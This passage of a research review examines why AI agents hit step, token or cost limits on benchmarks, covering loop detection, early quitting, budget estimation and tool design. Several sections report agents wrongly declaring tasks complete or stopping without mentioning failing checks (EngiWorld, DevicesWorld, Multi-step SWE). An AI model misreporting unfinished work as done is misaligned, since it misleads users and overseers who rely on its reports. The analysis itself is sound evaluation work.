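Rules that stop a stuck agent can have an even larger effect on the limit-hit rate. In the maze benchmark from *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), the step limit is three times the length of the shortest solution. A separate rule ends the run after 30 consecutive steps in which the agent hasn't moved, picked anything up or changed any mechanism. That rule ended 139 of 150 runs. The other 11 ended in success or at the step limit, so the limit-hit rate is at most 7%. The agent can't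 end a run itself, so without the rule those 139 runs would have continued until the agent solved the maze or reached the limit. These agents had already spent 30 steps changing nothing, so most would probably have reached the limit, and the published rate would have been close to 100%.

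## Does hitting the limit mean the agent was looping?

Most scaffolds, unlike the one in the maze benchmark, have no rule for ending stuck runs early, so only some of the runs that reach a limit will be loops. Researchers who have examined these runs find that looping is common, especially in weaker models. The rate they report depends heavily on how they detect loops, and some of their detectors would also flag agents that were doing well.

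### AgentBench's measure of repetition

Liu and colleagues concluded that AgentBench runs end as Task Limit Exceeded mainly because models repeat what they have already written. They tested this with a measure called P(n, t), the share of those runs in which at least two of the agent's last n replies have a similarity of t or more. For a run with m replies, r_1 to r_m:

P(n, t) = (runs with some i and j where m − n < i < j ≤ m and Rouge-L(r_i, r_j) ≥ t) ÷ (all Task Limit Exceeded runs)

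Rouge-L is a standard score for how closely two texts match. It is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing other words in between. If that sequence has L words and the texts have a and b words, the score is 2L / (a + b). The score ranges from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for identical texts. For example, "open the drawer" and "close the drawer" share the two-word sequence "the drawer", so they score 4/6, or 0.67.

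The table applies the measure to four invented runs, with n = 3.

| Run | Last three replies | Highest score for any pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | open the fridge; close the fridge; open the fridge | 1.00 |
| 2 | find flights from Paris to Oslo; find flights from Paris to Rome; compare the two fares | 0.83 |
| 3 | run the tests; read the login file; edit line 40 | 0.29 |
| 4 | open the drawer; close the drawer; leave the room | 0.67 |

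Two of the four runs contain a pair that scores at least 0.8, so P(3, 0.8) is 50%. Run 2 counts as repetition even though its agent is doing something sensible. Run 4 has no such pair, but if its agent keeps entering the room, opening the drawer, closing it and leaving, a window of n = 5 would contain "leave the room" twice. P(5, 0.8) would then be 75%, provided run 3 still had no similar pair. Liu and colleagues use much the same example to explain why they looked further back than the final two replies.

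On the real runs, P(10, 0.8) was over 90%.

### Problems with the 90% figure

Part of this result follows from the definition of the category, which includes runs that ended because the model was repeating itself. Liu and colleagues print a House Holding run in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had to put a clean bar of soap on a countertop. The agent opened cabinet 1, found a cloth, closed the cabinet, and tried to examine cabinet 2 without going to it first. The simulator returned a message that cabinet 1 was closed, so the agent examined cabinet 1, opened it again and found the same cloth. It opened that cabinet five times in 21 replies. The last three replies are identical, which is enough to end a House Holding run, so repetition probably ended this run before it reached the round limit.

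This circularity can't explain the whole result, because most Task Limit Exceeded runs did reach the round limit. Even if nearly half of them had ended because of repetition, the total could exceed 90% only if more than 80% of the others also contained a similar pair.

A bigger problem is that Liu and colleagues give no comparable figure for completed runs. The test is easy to meet, since ten replies make 45 pairs and one similar pair is enough. GPT-4 solved the same soap task in 20 replies, and that run also meets the test. Its last ten replies include "ACTION: go to sinkbasin 1" and "ACTION: go to countertop 1". Each has five words, and four of them match in order, so the pair scores exactly 0.8, which is enough to count as repetitive.

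Even a figure for completed runs would need care, because half of those runs took six rounds or fewer, so each has at most 15 pairs to compare, while the average Task Limit Exceeded run took 25.5 rounds. A fair comparison would use only completed runs with at least ten rounds.

The measure also doesn't always describe the end of the run. AgentBench's scaffold drops older messages once the history passes 3,500 tokens, and an agent may repeat earlier attempts only because it can no longer see them. To exclude this effect, Liu and colleagues cut each run at 3,500 tokens before taking its last n replies. In a longer run, those replies come from the middle, and the agent may have been doing something else by the time it reached the limit.

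The 90% figure therefore shows that similar replies were very common in the cut-off runs of these older models, but the share of runs that were actually stuck could be much lower.

### Looping in more recent runs

The most direct recent breakdown comes from a benchmark where agents forecast facts about scientific research, such as which of four new papers will gather the most citations. The agents search an offline archive and have a limit of 15, 30 or 50 messages. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of Time*, had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, read the logs of 1,759 runs. Of these, 504 (29%) had reached the limit without an answer. The judge's explanations for 502 of them fall into seven groups:

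| Cause | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Looping or thrashing | 183 | 36% |
| Looping that used up the budget | 100 | 20% |
| Budget exhaustion | 145 | 29% |
| Errors in the tools or environment | 22 | 4% |
| Missing files or data | 6 | 1% |
| Ambiguity that the agent didn't resolve | 1 | Under 1% |
| Anything else | 45 | 9% |

The two categories that mention looping total 283 runs, or 56%. Every run in the table exhausted its budget, so the 145 with only that label are probably those where the judge identified no more specific cause. These runs are the most likely to have been slow or to have had too tight a limit.

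The 56% may be too high. "Thrashing" can cover an agent that tries many different things without getting anywhere, which isn't a loop in the usual sense. The judge's instructions also gave looping, ambiguity and over-exploration as possible causes, but not a limit that was too small.

As with AgentBench, there is no direct comparison with successful runs. The judge noted redundant steps in 78.6% of the runs that finished with a correct answer, so some wasted effort is normal. But that figure can't be compared directly with the 56%, because the judge was asked about redundancy in the successful runs and about why the agent had not finished in the cut-off runs.

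Many of the loops probably resulted from another problem. Of the obstacles that the judge identified in wrong and cut-off runs, Ye and colleagues classed 53% as problems with finding information and 23% as problems with extracting it from what the agent had found. An agent that can't find the right record may keep running slightly different searches until it reaches the message limit. In that case, a rule against repetition would end the run sooner without helping the agent find the record.

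*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares failed runs with successful ones. The agents reverse-engineer compiled programs, working out what each program does without its source code, to recover a hidden string called a flag. For each run, the researchers calculated the share of shell commands that repeated an earlier one, ignoring minor differences. Failed runs repeated commands more, with a Cliff's delta between −0.36 and −0.48.

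Cliff's delta compares every solved run with every failed run and takes the share of pairs in which the solved run has the higher value, minus the share in which the failed run does. For example, if two solved runs repeated 10% and 20% of their commands, and two failed runs repeated 15% and 40%, the failed run has the higher value in three of the four pairs, so delta is 1/4 − 3/4 = −0.5. If there are no ties, a delta of −0.48 means that the failed run was more repetitive in 74% of pairs, and −0.36 means 68%. The solved run was more repetitive in the other 26% and 32%.

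Command repetition was the strongest of several differences:

| Behavior | Cliff's delta, solved minus failed |
|---|---|
| Repeating commands | −0.36 to −0.48 |
| Analyzing the whole program again from scratch | −0.21 to −0.26 |
| Time spent running or debugging the program | −0.16 to −0.30 |
| Share of time spent writing and running scripts | +0.09 to +0.34 |
| Moving from reading the code to writing a solver | +0.22 to +0.38 |

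These figures come from the harder of two sets of challenges, and the same pattern appeared across all nine models. They compare solved runs with all failed runs, including those that ended for reasons other than a limit. Across both sets, about 69% of failures ended at a budget or round limit and 25% ended when the agent gave up, so the differences only approximate those between solved runs and runs that hit a limit.

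Run length probably explains some of the difference in repetition. The median failed run on the harder set took 12.2 minutes, compared with 1.9 minutes for a solved one. A command counts as repeated if it appeared anywhere earlier in the run, so a longer run has more chances to repeat one. Counting repeats within a fixed window, like the one in P(n, t), reduces this problem.

Benkraouda and colleagues also tracked how far each agent got through the stages of reverse engineering. On the harder set, agents showed an understanding of the program's control flow in 54% of both solved and failed runs, but they recognized its main algorithm in 76% of solved runs and only 46% of failed ones. This suggests that failing agents often reread the program because they haven't understood it. However, agents that reread more aren't necessarily weaker. Under the standard prompt, GPT-5 restarted its analysis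 about 9.6 times per run and Codex only 2.2 times, yet GPT-5 solved 39% of these challenges and Codex 28%.

### Loops that never repeat exactly

An agent can also be stuck while writing something different at every step. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026), a study of 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents, gives an example from the web framework Django. The task, django-15863, was to fix a function that lost precision when formatting decimal numbers, which required changing one line. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4 both attempted it with the SWE-agent scaffold. Claude browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit, checked it several times and submitted a correct fix after 37 actions. GPT-4 found the right file but edited it repeatedly, producing 28 syntax errors in 36 actions, and never ran the project's tests.

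Mehtiyev and Assunção don't report whether a limit ended GPT-4's run, but the number of steps can't explain the difference between the two runs, since Claude used one more. A search for identical actions could miss GPT-4's loop if each faulty edit was worded differently, but comparing the results would easily reveal it, because the same kind of error kept coming back.

Early coding agents often got stuck on failed edits. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced the scaffold of the same name, reports that GPT-4 Turbo made at least one failed edit in 51.7% of 2,294 runs. After one failed edit, its chance of eventually getting the edit right was 57.2%, and that chance fell further as failures accumulated. A model that sorted 248 unsuccessful runs by cause attributed 23.4% of them to a series of failed edits.

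Agents do sometimes get out of a loop. On another task, astropy-13579, Mehtiyev and Assunção compare two runs that both lasted 32 steps. An agent using the model Kimi K2 explored the code, went through a cycle of patches and failing tests, and eventually produced a patch that passed. An agent using GPT-4 started patching at the first step and never got out of a similar cycle. A scaffold that stopped agents after a few failed patches might have ended both runs, including the successful one.

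### Stuck runs and long runs

It is hard to tell automatically whether a phone agent is stuck or just on a long run. In their iOSWorld runs, Jang and colleagues tried counting any three near-identical actions in a row as a loop. For the frontier models, this rule flagged too many harmless actions, such as repeated scrolling and taps that landed close together. One app holds a history of 79 taxi rides, and an agent looking through it may repeat the same swipe several times and see new rides each time. When Claude Opus 4.6 worked from screenshots alone, it followed about 10% of its taps with another tap within 60 pixels, usually a sign that it had missed a button and was trying again.

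Jang and colleagues considered loops hard to tell apart from continued effort without human review, so they didn't divide the frontier models' runs that hit the limit into these two groups. It is unknown how many of those roughly 215 runs were loops.

The same rule worked well for Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, a smaller open model, because its loops were obvious. When asked to set an alarm for 6:45, the agent reached the right screen by step 5, then made the same downward swipe on the time picker 38 times in a row. It used all 50 steps without setting the time, adding the label or saving the alarm. Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each finished the task in 25 steps. The rule flagged 60 of Qwen's 119 failures, or about half. Those 119 include any runs that failed before reaching the limit, so this isn't the share of its limit endings that were loops.

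The frontier runs include clear examples of both kinds. On one task, Opus had to order food and then post a message in a work chat. Using only screenshots, it reached the checkout, spent the rest of its 50 steps trying to switch on a payment confirmation, and never opened the chat app. In another run, an agent had to use four apps to handle a flight, a ride, an alarm and a message. It had completed everything but the message when it ran out of steps. More steps would clearly have helped in that run, but in the food order the agent might just have kept trying the same control.

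Some runs are harder to classify. In one, Opus was asked to work out the user's commuting patterns. It opened the taxi app at step 3, found receipts in the email app at step 17 and reached the bank records at step 24. At step 50 it was still entering data in a spreadsheet and had met 45% of the checklist. Opus kept making progress, but an agent that entered data faster might have finished within the limit.

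Agents can also loop without reaching the limit. GPT-5.4 Mini spent 30 steps going through the filter menus of a restaurant app, lost track of its goal and stopped at step 37. Counting only runs that hit the limit would miss this loop.

An agent can also loop after it has finished the work. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a GPT-4.1 run on another one-line Django fix, where the tests passed at step 43. The agent carried on for 57 more steps, repeatedly reading the same directories, and the last five steps all gave the same output. The run used 2.6 million tokens, more than 1.5 million of them after the tests had passed. It lasted exactly 100 steps, which suggests that a cap ended it.

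Length alone is also a poor sign of looping. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, solved runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6, and the solved runs were longer on 263 of 416 tasks. Each of the 19 agents they studied did take longer when it failed, by 14% to 112%, but agents tend to fail on harder tasks, which take more steps anyway.

### What each detector can show

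Each way of detecting loops makes its own mistakes:

| Detector | Loops it can miss | Useful work it can flag |
|---|---|---|
| Identical actions in a row | Cycles of two or more actions; failed edits with different wording | Scrolling; tapping again after a miss |
| Similar replies within a window | Retries in different words | Orderly searches; short commands in a fixed format |
| Commands repeated at any point in the run | Retries with altered commands | Running the same tests after each edit |
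| No change in the environment | Opening and closing the same cabinet | Reading and analysis |
| Review by a person or model | Loops outside the part that the reviewer reads | Persistence that the reviewer mistakes for a loop |

If a rule flags only long enough streaks of identical actions, almost everything it flags will be a real loop, so the flagged share is a good minimum estimate of how many runs got stuck. For phone apps, three in a row is too few, but 38 leaves little doubt. WorldBench's rule of five makes more sense for office files, where repeating exactly the same edit or read rarely achieves anything. But even a rule of two would have missed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's cabinet loop, because the agent cycled through four different actions.

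Text similarity and command repetition are better for comparing groups of runs than for counting loops. Benkraouda and colleagues applied the same measure to failed and solved runs, so they can say the failed ones were more repetitive, but Liu and colleagues can't make the equivalent claim about runs that hit the limit. With either measure, researchers should compare runs of similar length and check how often successful runs also meet the test for looping.

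A rule based on changes to the environment suits tasks where progress must visibly change it, such as moving through a maze. It would work badly for reverse engineering, where an agent may need to read for a long time before it writes anything. Checking for a return to an earlier state, rather than for no change, would catch the cabinet loop, but it would also catch some useful backtracking. The researcher would therefore need to require several returns to the same state.

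Only reviewing a run can show why the agent was stuck, or whether it was still making progress at the limit, and the review's value depends on what information the reviewer has. In *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a model reviews failed coding runs using the agent's final actions, a short summary and the exit status. It must assign each run exactly one cause, and the options include "infinite_loop" and "endless_file_reading". If an agent read the wrong file 20 times, the reviewer could reasonably choose either the repeated reading or the wrong file as the cause, so the number of loops reported partly depends on how it chooses in such cases.

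A better procedure would let the reviewer read the whole run, ask separately whether the agent looped and when it last made progress, and have people check a sample of the answers. It would also help to hide from the reviewer how the run ended, as Benkraouda and colleagues did with the judge that assessed how well an agent had understood a program. The work is manageable for a benchmark of iOSWorld's size. Jang and colleagues had four people grade 128 runs to check their automatic judge, and a similar effort would cover more than half of the roughly 215 runs they couldn't classify.

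## Why do some models run out while others stop early?

An agent that is making no progress, whether or not it is looping, can stop by itself or continue until a limit ends the run. A model that gives up easily will therefore have a low limit-hit rate, even if it fails as often as a model that never gives up.

Suppose models C and D each attempt 100 tasks under a 50-step limit. Both quickly solve the same 50 tasks and cannot solve the other 50. On the unsolved tasks, C has a 1% chance of stopping after each step and D has a 5% chance. The chance of lasting all 50 steps is therefore 0.99^50, or 61%, for C and 0.95^50, or 8%, for D. Both models succeed on 50% of tasks, but on average C hits the limit in about 30% of all runs and D in about 4%.

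Two real models came close to this in iOSWorld when they worked from screenshots alone. Jang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 38 of the 133 tasks and Gemini 3 Flash passed 37. On the 46 memory tasks, Sonnet averaged 49.8 of the 50 steps allowed, so at least three-quarters of its runs must have used all 50. Gemini averaged 23.5 steps, so fewer than half of its runs could have used all 50. Gemini passed ten of the memory tasks and Sonnet passed six.

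### How failures ended on Reveree

The reverse-engineering benchmark Reveree offers the clearest comparison of models, because Benkraouda and colleagues kept the scaffold, tools and limits the same throughout. They tested nine models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 88 challenges, 27 from the student competition picoCTF and 61 from a harder set, NYU-CTF. Each agent had one attempt per challenge, with a $3 limit.

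They used the scaffold from *D-CIPHER* (2025), in which a planner hands tasks to executor agents and receives a summary of each result. Only the planner can submit a flag or give up. The scaffold ends the run if the planner uses up its rounds (30 in the standard setting) or if the agents' combined spending reaches the cost limit. After submitting a wrong flag, the planner learns that it is wrong and can keep working, so a failed run can end only if the planner gives up, the run hits a limit or something breaks down.

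The 852 failed runs ended as follows:

| Ending | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Money limit | 50% |
| Giving up | 25% |
| Planner-round limit | 19% |
| Tool error | 4% |
| Killed or timed out | 2% |

These averages hide large differences between models. The next table gives the main published figures for seven of the nine models, with solve rates under the standard prompt.

| Model | Solve rate | How its failures ended |
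|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.4% | Money limit 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.1% | Money limit 95% |
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | Money limit 69%, round limit 26%, giving up 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.9% | Round limit 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.8% | Errors 37% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.8% | Money limit 73%, giving up 24% |
| Codex | 44.7% | Giving up 98% |

GPT-5.4 and Codex solved similar numbers of challenges, but GPT-5.4 reached the cost limit in roughly 37% of all its runs (73% of the 51% that failed), while Codex reached any limit in at most about 1%. Ranking the models by lowest limit-hit rate would put Codex first, although it solved the fewest challenges.

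Codex also accounts for most of the giving up in the overall figures. Four of the models, including Codex, ran under four prompts, while the other five ran under only one. Codex's solve rates imply about 180 failures across the four prompts. If it gave up in 98% of them, it accounts for about 175 of the roughly 213 runs in which an agent gave up. Without Codex, agents would have given up in only about 6% of failed runs, so the overall 25% is a poor guide to what a typical model does.

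Most of the time, Codex probably saved money by quitting and would not have solved the challenge by continuing. When the researchers instructed it to persist, it solved only 10–15% of the challenges it had failed, even though on average it had reached 62% of the stages of reverse engineering that they tracked, more than any other model. Codex cost $0.86 per solved challenge, and the other models cost between $2.11 and $2.87.

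### What a dollar limit buys

In its failed runs, GPT-5.4 reached the $3 limit after 129 executor turns, while GPT-5 reached it after 177. With the planner's costs included, that is about 2.3 cents per executor turn for GPT-5.4 and 1.7 cents for GPT-5. A turn can cost more because the provider charges more per token or because the model reads and writes more tokens. Either way, the agent has fewer chances to explore the program before it reaches the limit.

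The cost per turn also affects which limit an agent reaches first. GPT-5 used up its planner rounds in 26% of its failures, while GPT-5.4 did so in at most about 3%. Haiku often ran out of rounds before it had spent $3, probably because it is the smallest and cheapest of the Claude models, while Sonnet almost always ran out of money first.

Price differences can be much larger than this. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on simulated patient-advocacy cases, such as finding out which insurer will pay for a patient's walker and then ordering it. Each run had a 150-action limit and no dollar limit. Claude Opus 5 averaged 70.7 steps and $5.46 per case, or 7.7 cents a step. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 62.2 steps and $0.20 per case, or about 0.3 cents a step.

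If the benchmark had used Reveree's $3 limit instead, Opus 5 would have run out after about 39 steps at its average cost per step, while Luna could have taken more than 900. The limit would therefore have cut off many of Opus 5's runs and almost none of Luna's. Yet Opus 5 achieved all the required outcomes in 81.6% of its runs, the highest rate of any model, compared with 44.0% for Luna.

A dollar limit makes sense for a buyer who wants to know how much work an agent can do for $3. It is less suitable for comparing models' abilities, because a provider could lower a model's limit-hit rate just by cutting its price.

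### Do weaker models run out more often?

On WorldBench, the benchmark of office tasks with a cap of 30 steps, some models run out of steps while others stop early. The table shows results from Ranaldi and colleagues for all nine models. Success means the agent did the task correctly and left unrelated files unchanged. The last column covers tasks where the requested work was correct.

| Model | Success rate | Runs that hit the cap | Runs that finished cleanly | Average steps when the work was correct |
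|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.2% | 10% | 88% | 8.7 |
| GPT-5 | 48.8% | 17% | 82% | 7.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 48.0% | 19% | 78% | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.6% | 17% | 79% | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.6% | 25% | 68% | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.1% | 34% | 58% | 13.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.5% | 52% | 41% | 18.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 11.6% | 55% | 38% | 18.8 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 10.8% | 58% | 35% | 19.5 |

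The weaker models run out partly because they need more steps even when they succeed. In successful runs, EuroLLM-9B averaged 19.5 steps, about ten below the limit, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 8.7. The weaker models also lost more steps to malformed replies.

The models also differed in how they failed, and the better ones mostly failed by finishing cleanly with something wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished cleanly in 88% of its runs but succeeded in only 49.2%, so at least 39% of its runs finished cleanly and failed, which is at least three-quarters of its failures. For EuroLLM-9B, clean finishes accounted for at most 39% of failures, and cap hits were the largest single category, at 43%.

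Success rate alone doesn't determine how often a model hits the limit, though. The top three models had nearly the same success rate, but GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B hit the limit almost twice as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-4o hit it as often as GPT-5, but its success rate was about ten percentage points lower.

The pattern can also go the other way. When agents on iOSWorld received both a screenshot and a text description of the screen, GPT-5.4 Mini had the lowest pass rate of the five frontier models, at 15.8%, and was especially likely to quit. Jang and colleagues labelled 47% of its failures (about 53 of 112) as "gave up", compared with 26% for the five models together and about 18% for the other four. GPT-5.4 Mini accounted for nearly half of all the runs with that label.

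Part of this difference comes from the checklist threshold that separates giving up from a premature stop. A weak model makes less progress, so more of its early stops fall below the threshold. Still, a model with a low success rate can stop early rather than hit a limit, as GPT-5.4 Mini did on iOSWorld and Codex did on Reveree.

### Why agents stop early

The results from Vasudevan and colleagues count against the explanation that agents stop early because they don't know how much of their budget is left. Their prompt showed each agent the 150-action limit and the number of actions remaining. Of the 1,053 runs that didn't achieve all the required outcomes, 744 (71%) ended because the agent chose to finish with work still open, and 219 (21%) reached the limit. Gemini 3.7 Flash ended all 87 of its incomplete runs before the limit. It averaged 46.2 steps across all its runs, so it typically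 had about 100 actions left.

More often, the agent seems to stop because it misjudges the task as complete. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on professional engineering software and gave them separate commands for declaring success and failure. The agent declared success in 49% of failed runs and failure in only 5%. Another 45% ended at the turn limit. In *DevicesWorld* (2026), where agents work across several devices, 58.3% of failed runs ended with the agent wrongly declaring the task complete, and the other 41.7% used up the budget. The split between these outcomes varied clearly between the systems tested, as it did on Reveree.

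*WebArena-Pro* (2026) reports a slightly higher share of failures that hit the limit for web agents. Eight models made 2,400 runs with a 50-step limit, and 878 of the 1,683 failures (52.2%) reached it. In some of the other failures, the agent filtered by the wrong category or answered from a title without opening the video or document it was asked to check, although it had plenty of steps left to do so.

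*Multi-step SWE*, where agents repeatedly extend their own code, labelled a sample of 2,157 final reports to see what agents claimed when they stopped. In 52% of failed stages, the agent reported that the stage was complete and mentioned no failing check or missing requirement. The two Claude models reported gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed stages, compared with at most 37% for any other model. They also stopped with time left, so recognizing a gap didn't necessarily lead them to fix it.

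Agents in this study usually stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, sometimes despite having evidence that more work was needed. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 was moving code from Python 2 to Python 3.14, and a type checker it had written flagged 11 methods. The agent judged the methods acceptable and stopped.

For the same model and stage, passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long, with a median ratio of 1.05. On Reveree, however, failed runs took far longer than successful ones. The feedback the agents received probably explains much of this difference. On Reveree, an agent that submits a wrong flag finds out immediately, so it knows the task is unfinished and must either continue or quit. A coding agent whose own tests pass may have no sign that the grader's tests will fail, so it stops at about the same point whether it has succeeded or failed. Benchmarks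 where agents find out when they are wrong will tend to have fewer false declarations of success and more runs that reach the limit.

Some agents stop because they misunderstand what the user expects. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7 Max had to carry out a multi-stage research task. It wrote a hypothesis, said it was ready for the next instruction and stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had written no experiment code and scored zero. The study describes this as giving up, but the agent may have expected a user to reply.

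### Do models know when they are running out?

To decide well between stopping and continuing, an agent needs to judge how much work remains and whether it can still succeed. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested this with five models in four environments:

- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, with a budget of 2,500 tokens.
- Search-R1, which requires several searches to answer a question, with a budget of 3,500 tokens.
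- SWE-bench, the benchmark of real software bugs, with up to 160 turns.
- Warehouse, a simulated business with budgets for money, time and storage space.

The researchers recorded each agent's run without enforcing the budget. Afterwards, they showed the same model the run up to a given turn, with a summary of what it had used so far, and asked whether it could still finish within the budget. If it answered yes, it had to estimate the lowest and highest amounts it would still need; if not, it had to answer "impossible". They repeated this for every turn except the last, but for SWE-bench they used only a sample of turns. Because they asked after the run, the estimates didn't use up the agent's tokens.

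For successful runs, the score rewarded estimates that were both correct and narrow. If R is the amount the agent actually went on to use, an estimate from L to H scores:

S = max(0, 1 − (H − L) / R) if L ≤ R ≤ H, and 0 otherwise

If the agent went on to use 1,000 tokens, an estimate of 800 to 1,100 would score 0.7. An estimate of 400 to 900 would score zero because the true figure was higher. An estimate of 0 to 2,000 would also score zero because the range is too wide to be useful.

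The models were too optimistic. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, their estimates were too low more often than too high. On runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last 20% of the run.

Even in Sokoban, where failure ought to be easier to recognize, the models' accuracy on failed runs improved most in the later part of the run. The agent can't pull a box out of a corner, so one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable long before the tokens run out.

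Lin and colleagues judged the answers in hindsight, counting "impossible" as right at every turn of a run that eventually failed. But a run that failed may still have had a reasonable chance at the 60% mark, so "feasible" wouldn't always be a mistake at that point. Agent B in the earlier example, for instance, might have succeeded if the scaffold hadn't stopped it.

Agents that succeeded more often weren't reliably better at judging their chances. Across the 20 combinations, the correlation between success and the accuracy of feasibility answers was about 0.35. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most Sokoban puzzles (56.2%) but scored only 16.0% on detecting failure, a measure that penalizes both missed failures and false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 39.1% of the puzzles and scored 79.9% on detecting failure.

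### Training models to recognize failure

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these estimates on Sokoban, using examples with correct answers. Its accuracy on the feasibility question rose from 25.5% to about 90%. They conclude that the model already had the ability and mainly needed to learn how to express it. The low starting score supports this. Half of the test cases were possible, so always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. The untrained model probably scored lower because many of its answers were in an unusable format, so much of the apparent improvement probably came from learning the format.

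Estimating the remaining budget was harder to teach. The model's ranges contained the true amount 10.5% of the time, rising to 47% after the researchers added reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Reinforcement learning failed without the worked examples, as the model either answered "impossible" every time or produced answers in an invalid format.

The training also didn't carry over well. When trained models were tested on a different task, their reward was only 17–36% of what it had been on the original one. Training directly on SWE-bench didn't help much either. The model reached only 28.9% accuracy and used the correct format in about half of its answers. Better judgment would be most useful in coding, where runs are among the longest and most expensive.

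### How much compute late recognition wastes

Lin and colleagues estimated the waste by calculating what would have happened if each recorded run had stopped the first time the model answered "impossible". Stopping then would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have ended some runs that went on to succeed, lowering success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant would have saved the most, but it also raised the most false alarms, answering "impossible" at 6.6% of the points it judged in successful runs. Opus 4.7 would have saved the least, with a false alarm rate of only 2.2%.

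The savings were largest on Warehouse and SWE-bench, smaller on Sokoban and close to zero on Search-R1, where most runs were too short for an early warning to help. Warehouse has no natural pass or fail, so the researchers paired half of the recorded runs with targets or budgets that the runs didn't meet. This added 64 constructed failures for each model, 38% of the failures counted for Opus 4.7. The Warehouse and overall savings may therefore be a poor guide to the savings on a benchmark with ordinary failures.

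Stopping runs early based on these answers would also change the models' limit-hit rates by different amounts. This rule would have stopped 58% of GPT-5.2 Instant's failed runs (124 of 215), but only 37% of Opus 4.7's (62 of 169).

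## How much do the scaffold and tools change the rate?

Changing a model's tools can change how often it hits a limit, even when the tasks and limits stay the same. In one set of retail tasks, GPT-4.1 reached a limit in five of 30 runs, and in none after researchers changed what the tools returned. Scaffolds also differ in how many steps and tokens they use to do the same work, so one can reach a limit that another stays well within.

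### Tools that use up the budget

The retail result comes from *Aegis*, which gave agents 20 steps and 20,000 tokens per task. Running out of steps or tokens caused five of GPT-4.1's 11 failures (45%) on retail tasks and five of its six failures (83%) on customer-management tasks, where the agent answers questions from a company's sales and support records. Each set had 30 tasks, so the limit-hit rate was 17% of runs in each. (*Aegis* also puts 88% of the retail failures in a different category, which contradicts the 45%, but its table of counts supports the 45%.) These rates may be slightly too low because *Aegis* classified each failed run by its first mistake, so a run with an early error that later hit a limit would count under the error.

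In customer management, the agents mostly ran out of tokens. One tool fetches a list of support cases, and another takes that list as input and calculates the average handling time. To pass the list from the first tool to the second, the model has to write it out in full. One task returned more than 200 cases. If each case took 40 tokens, the agent would use 8,000 tokens to read the list and another 8,000 to copy it, leaving 4,000 for everything else.

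In retail, the agents mostly ran out of steps. They had long exchanges with the simulated customer and looked up product details repeatedly. They also spent four to seven of their 20 steps fetching the customer's profile and then orders, although every task needed both.

The researchers then changed the tools without changing the model, its prompts or the limits. When the agent requested support cases, the environment also calculated and returned the average, and when it requested a customer's profile, the reply included the orders. Returning data the agent doesn't need wastes some tokens, so this works best where one request nearly always follows another. Other changes included sorting products by price and telling the agent how many records it had not yet retrieved.

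The table shows GPT-4.1's results on 30 tasks of each type.

| Tasks | Failures before | Ran out before | Failures after | Ran out after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 11 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Customer management | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Airline | 12 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| File system | 13 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Medical records | 11 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| All | 53 | 12 | 32 | 8 |

Of the ten retail and customer-management tasks where the agent had hit the limit, it now solved six. It still hit the limit on two customer-management tasks, because the list of cases was too long even without the copying. It failed the remaining two, both retail tasks, without hitting the limit, so the limit was probably not the only problem there.

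In the medical tasks, the agent hit the token limit more often with better tools. The original tool returned only part of a patient's record by default, and the agent often failed to detect this, so it finished early with a wrong answer. Once the tool reported how many records remained, the agent kept retrieving them, and four runs exceeded the token limit. The agent failed less than half as often, but the share of its failures caused by hitting the limit rose from zero to 80%.

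Across all five types of task, the number of runs that reached a limit fell from 12 to 8 out of 150, a much smaller improvement than on the retail tasks alone. The researchers had designed the changes after studying failures on these same tasks. The average success rate across three models rose by 11.8 percentage points on these tasks and by 7.0 points on 100 others.

The new tools may make the tasks easier, since the environment now does some of the agent's arithmetic. That matters if the benchmark is supposed to test how well an agent copes with awkward tools. But if the limit is meant to penalize inefficient reasoning, as *Aegis* suggests, the original setup also penalized agents for using a tool that required them to copy out 200 records.

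### What a phone agent can see

Jang and colleagues ran each model on iOSWorld with screenshots alone and with screenshots plus a text description of the screen, under the same 50-step limit. The text is the phone's accessibility tree, which lists up to 200 buttons, fields and other items with their names, values and positions.

| Model | Pass rate, screenshots only | Pass rate with text | Average steps, screenshots only | Average steps with text |
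|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.3% | 51.9% | 42.3 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.6% | 46.6% | 43.7 | 37.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.3% | 39.8% | 45.2 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 26.3% | 15.8% | 42.7 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.8% | 28.6% | 21.2 | 31.0 |
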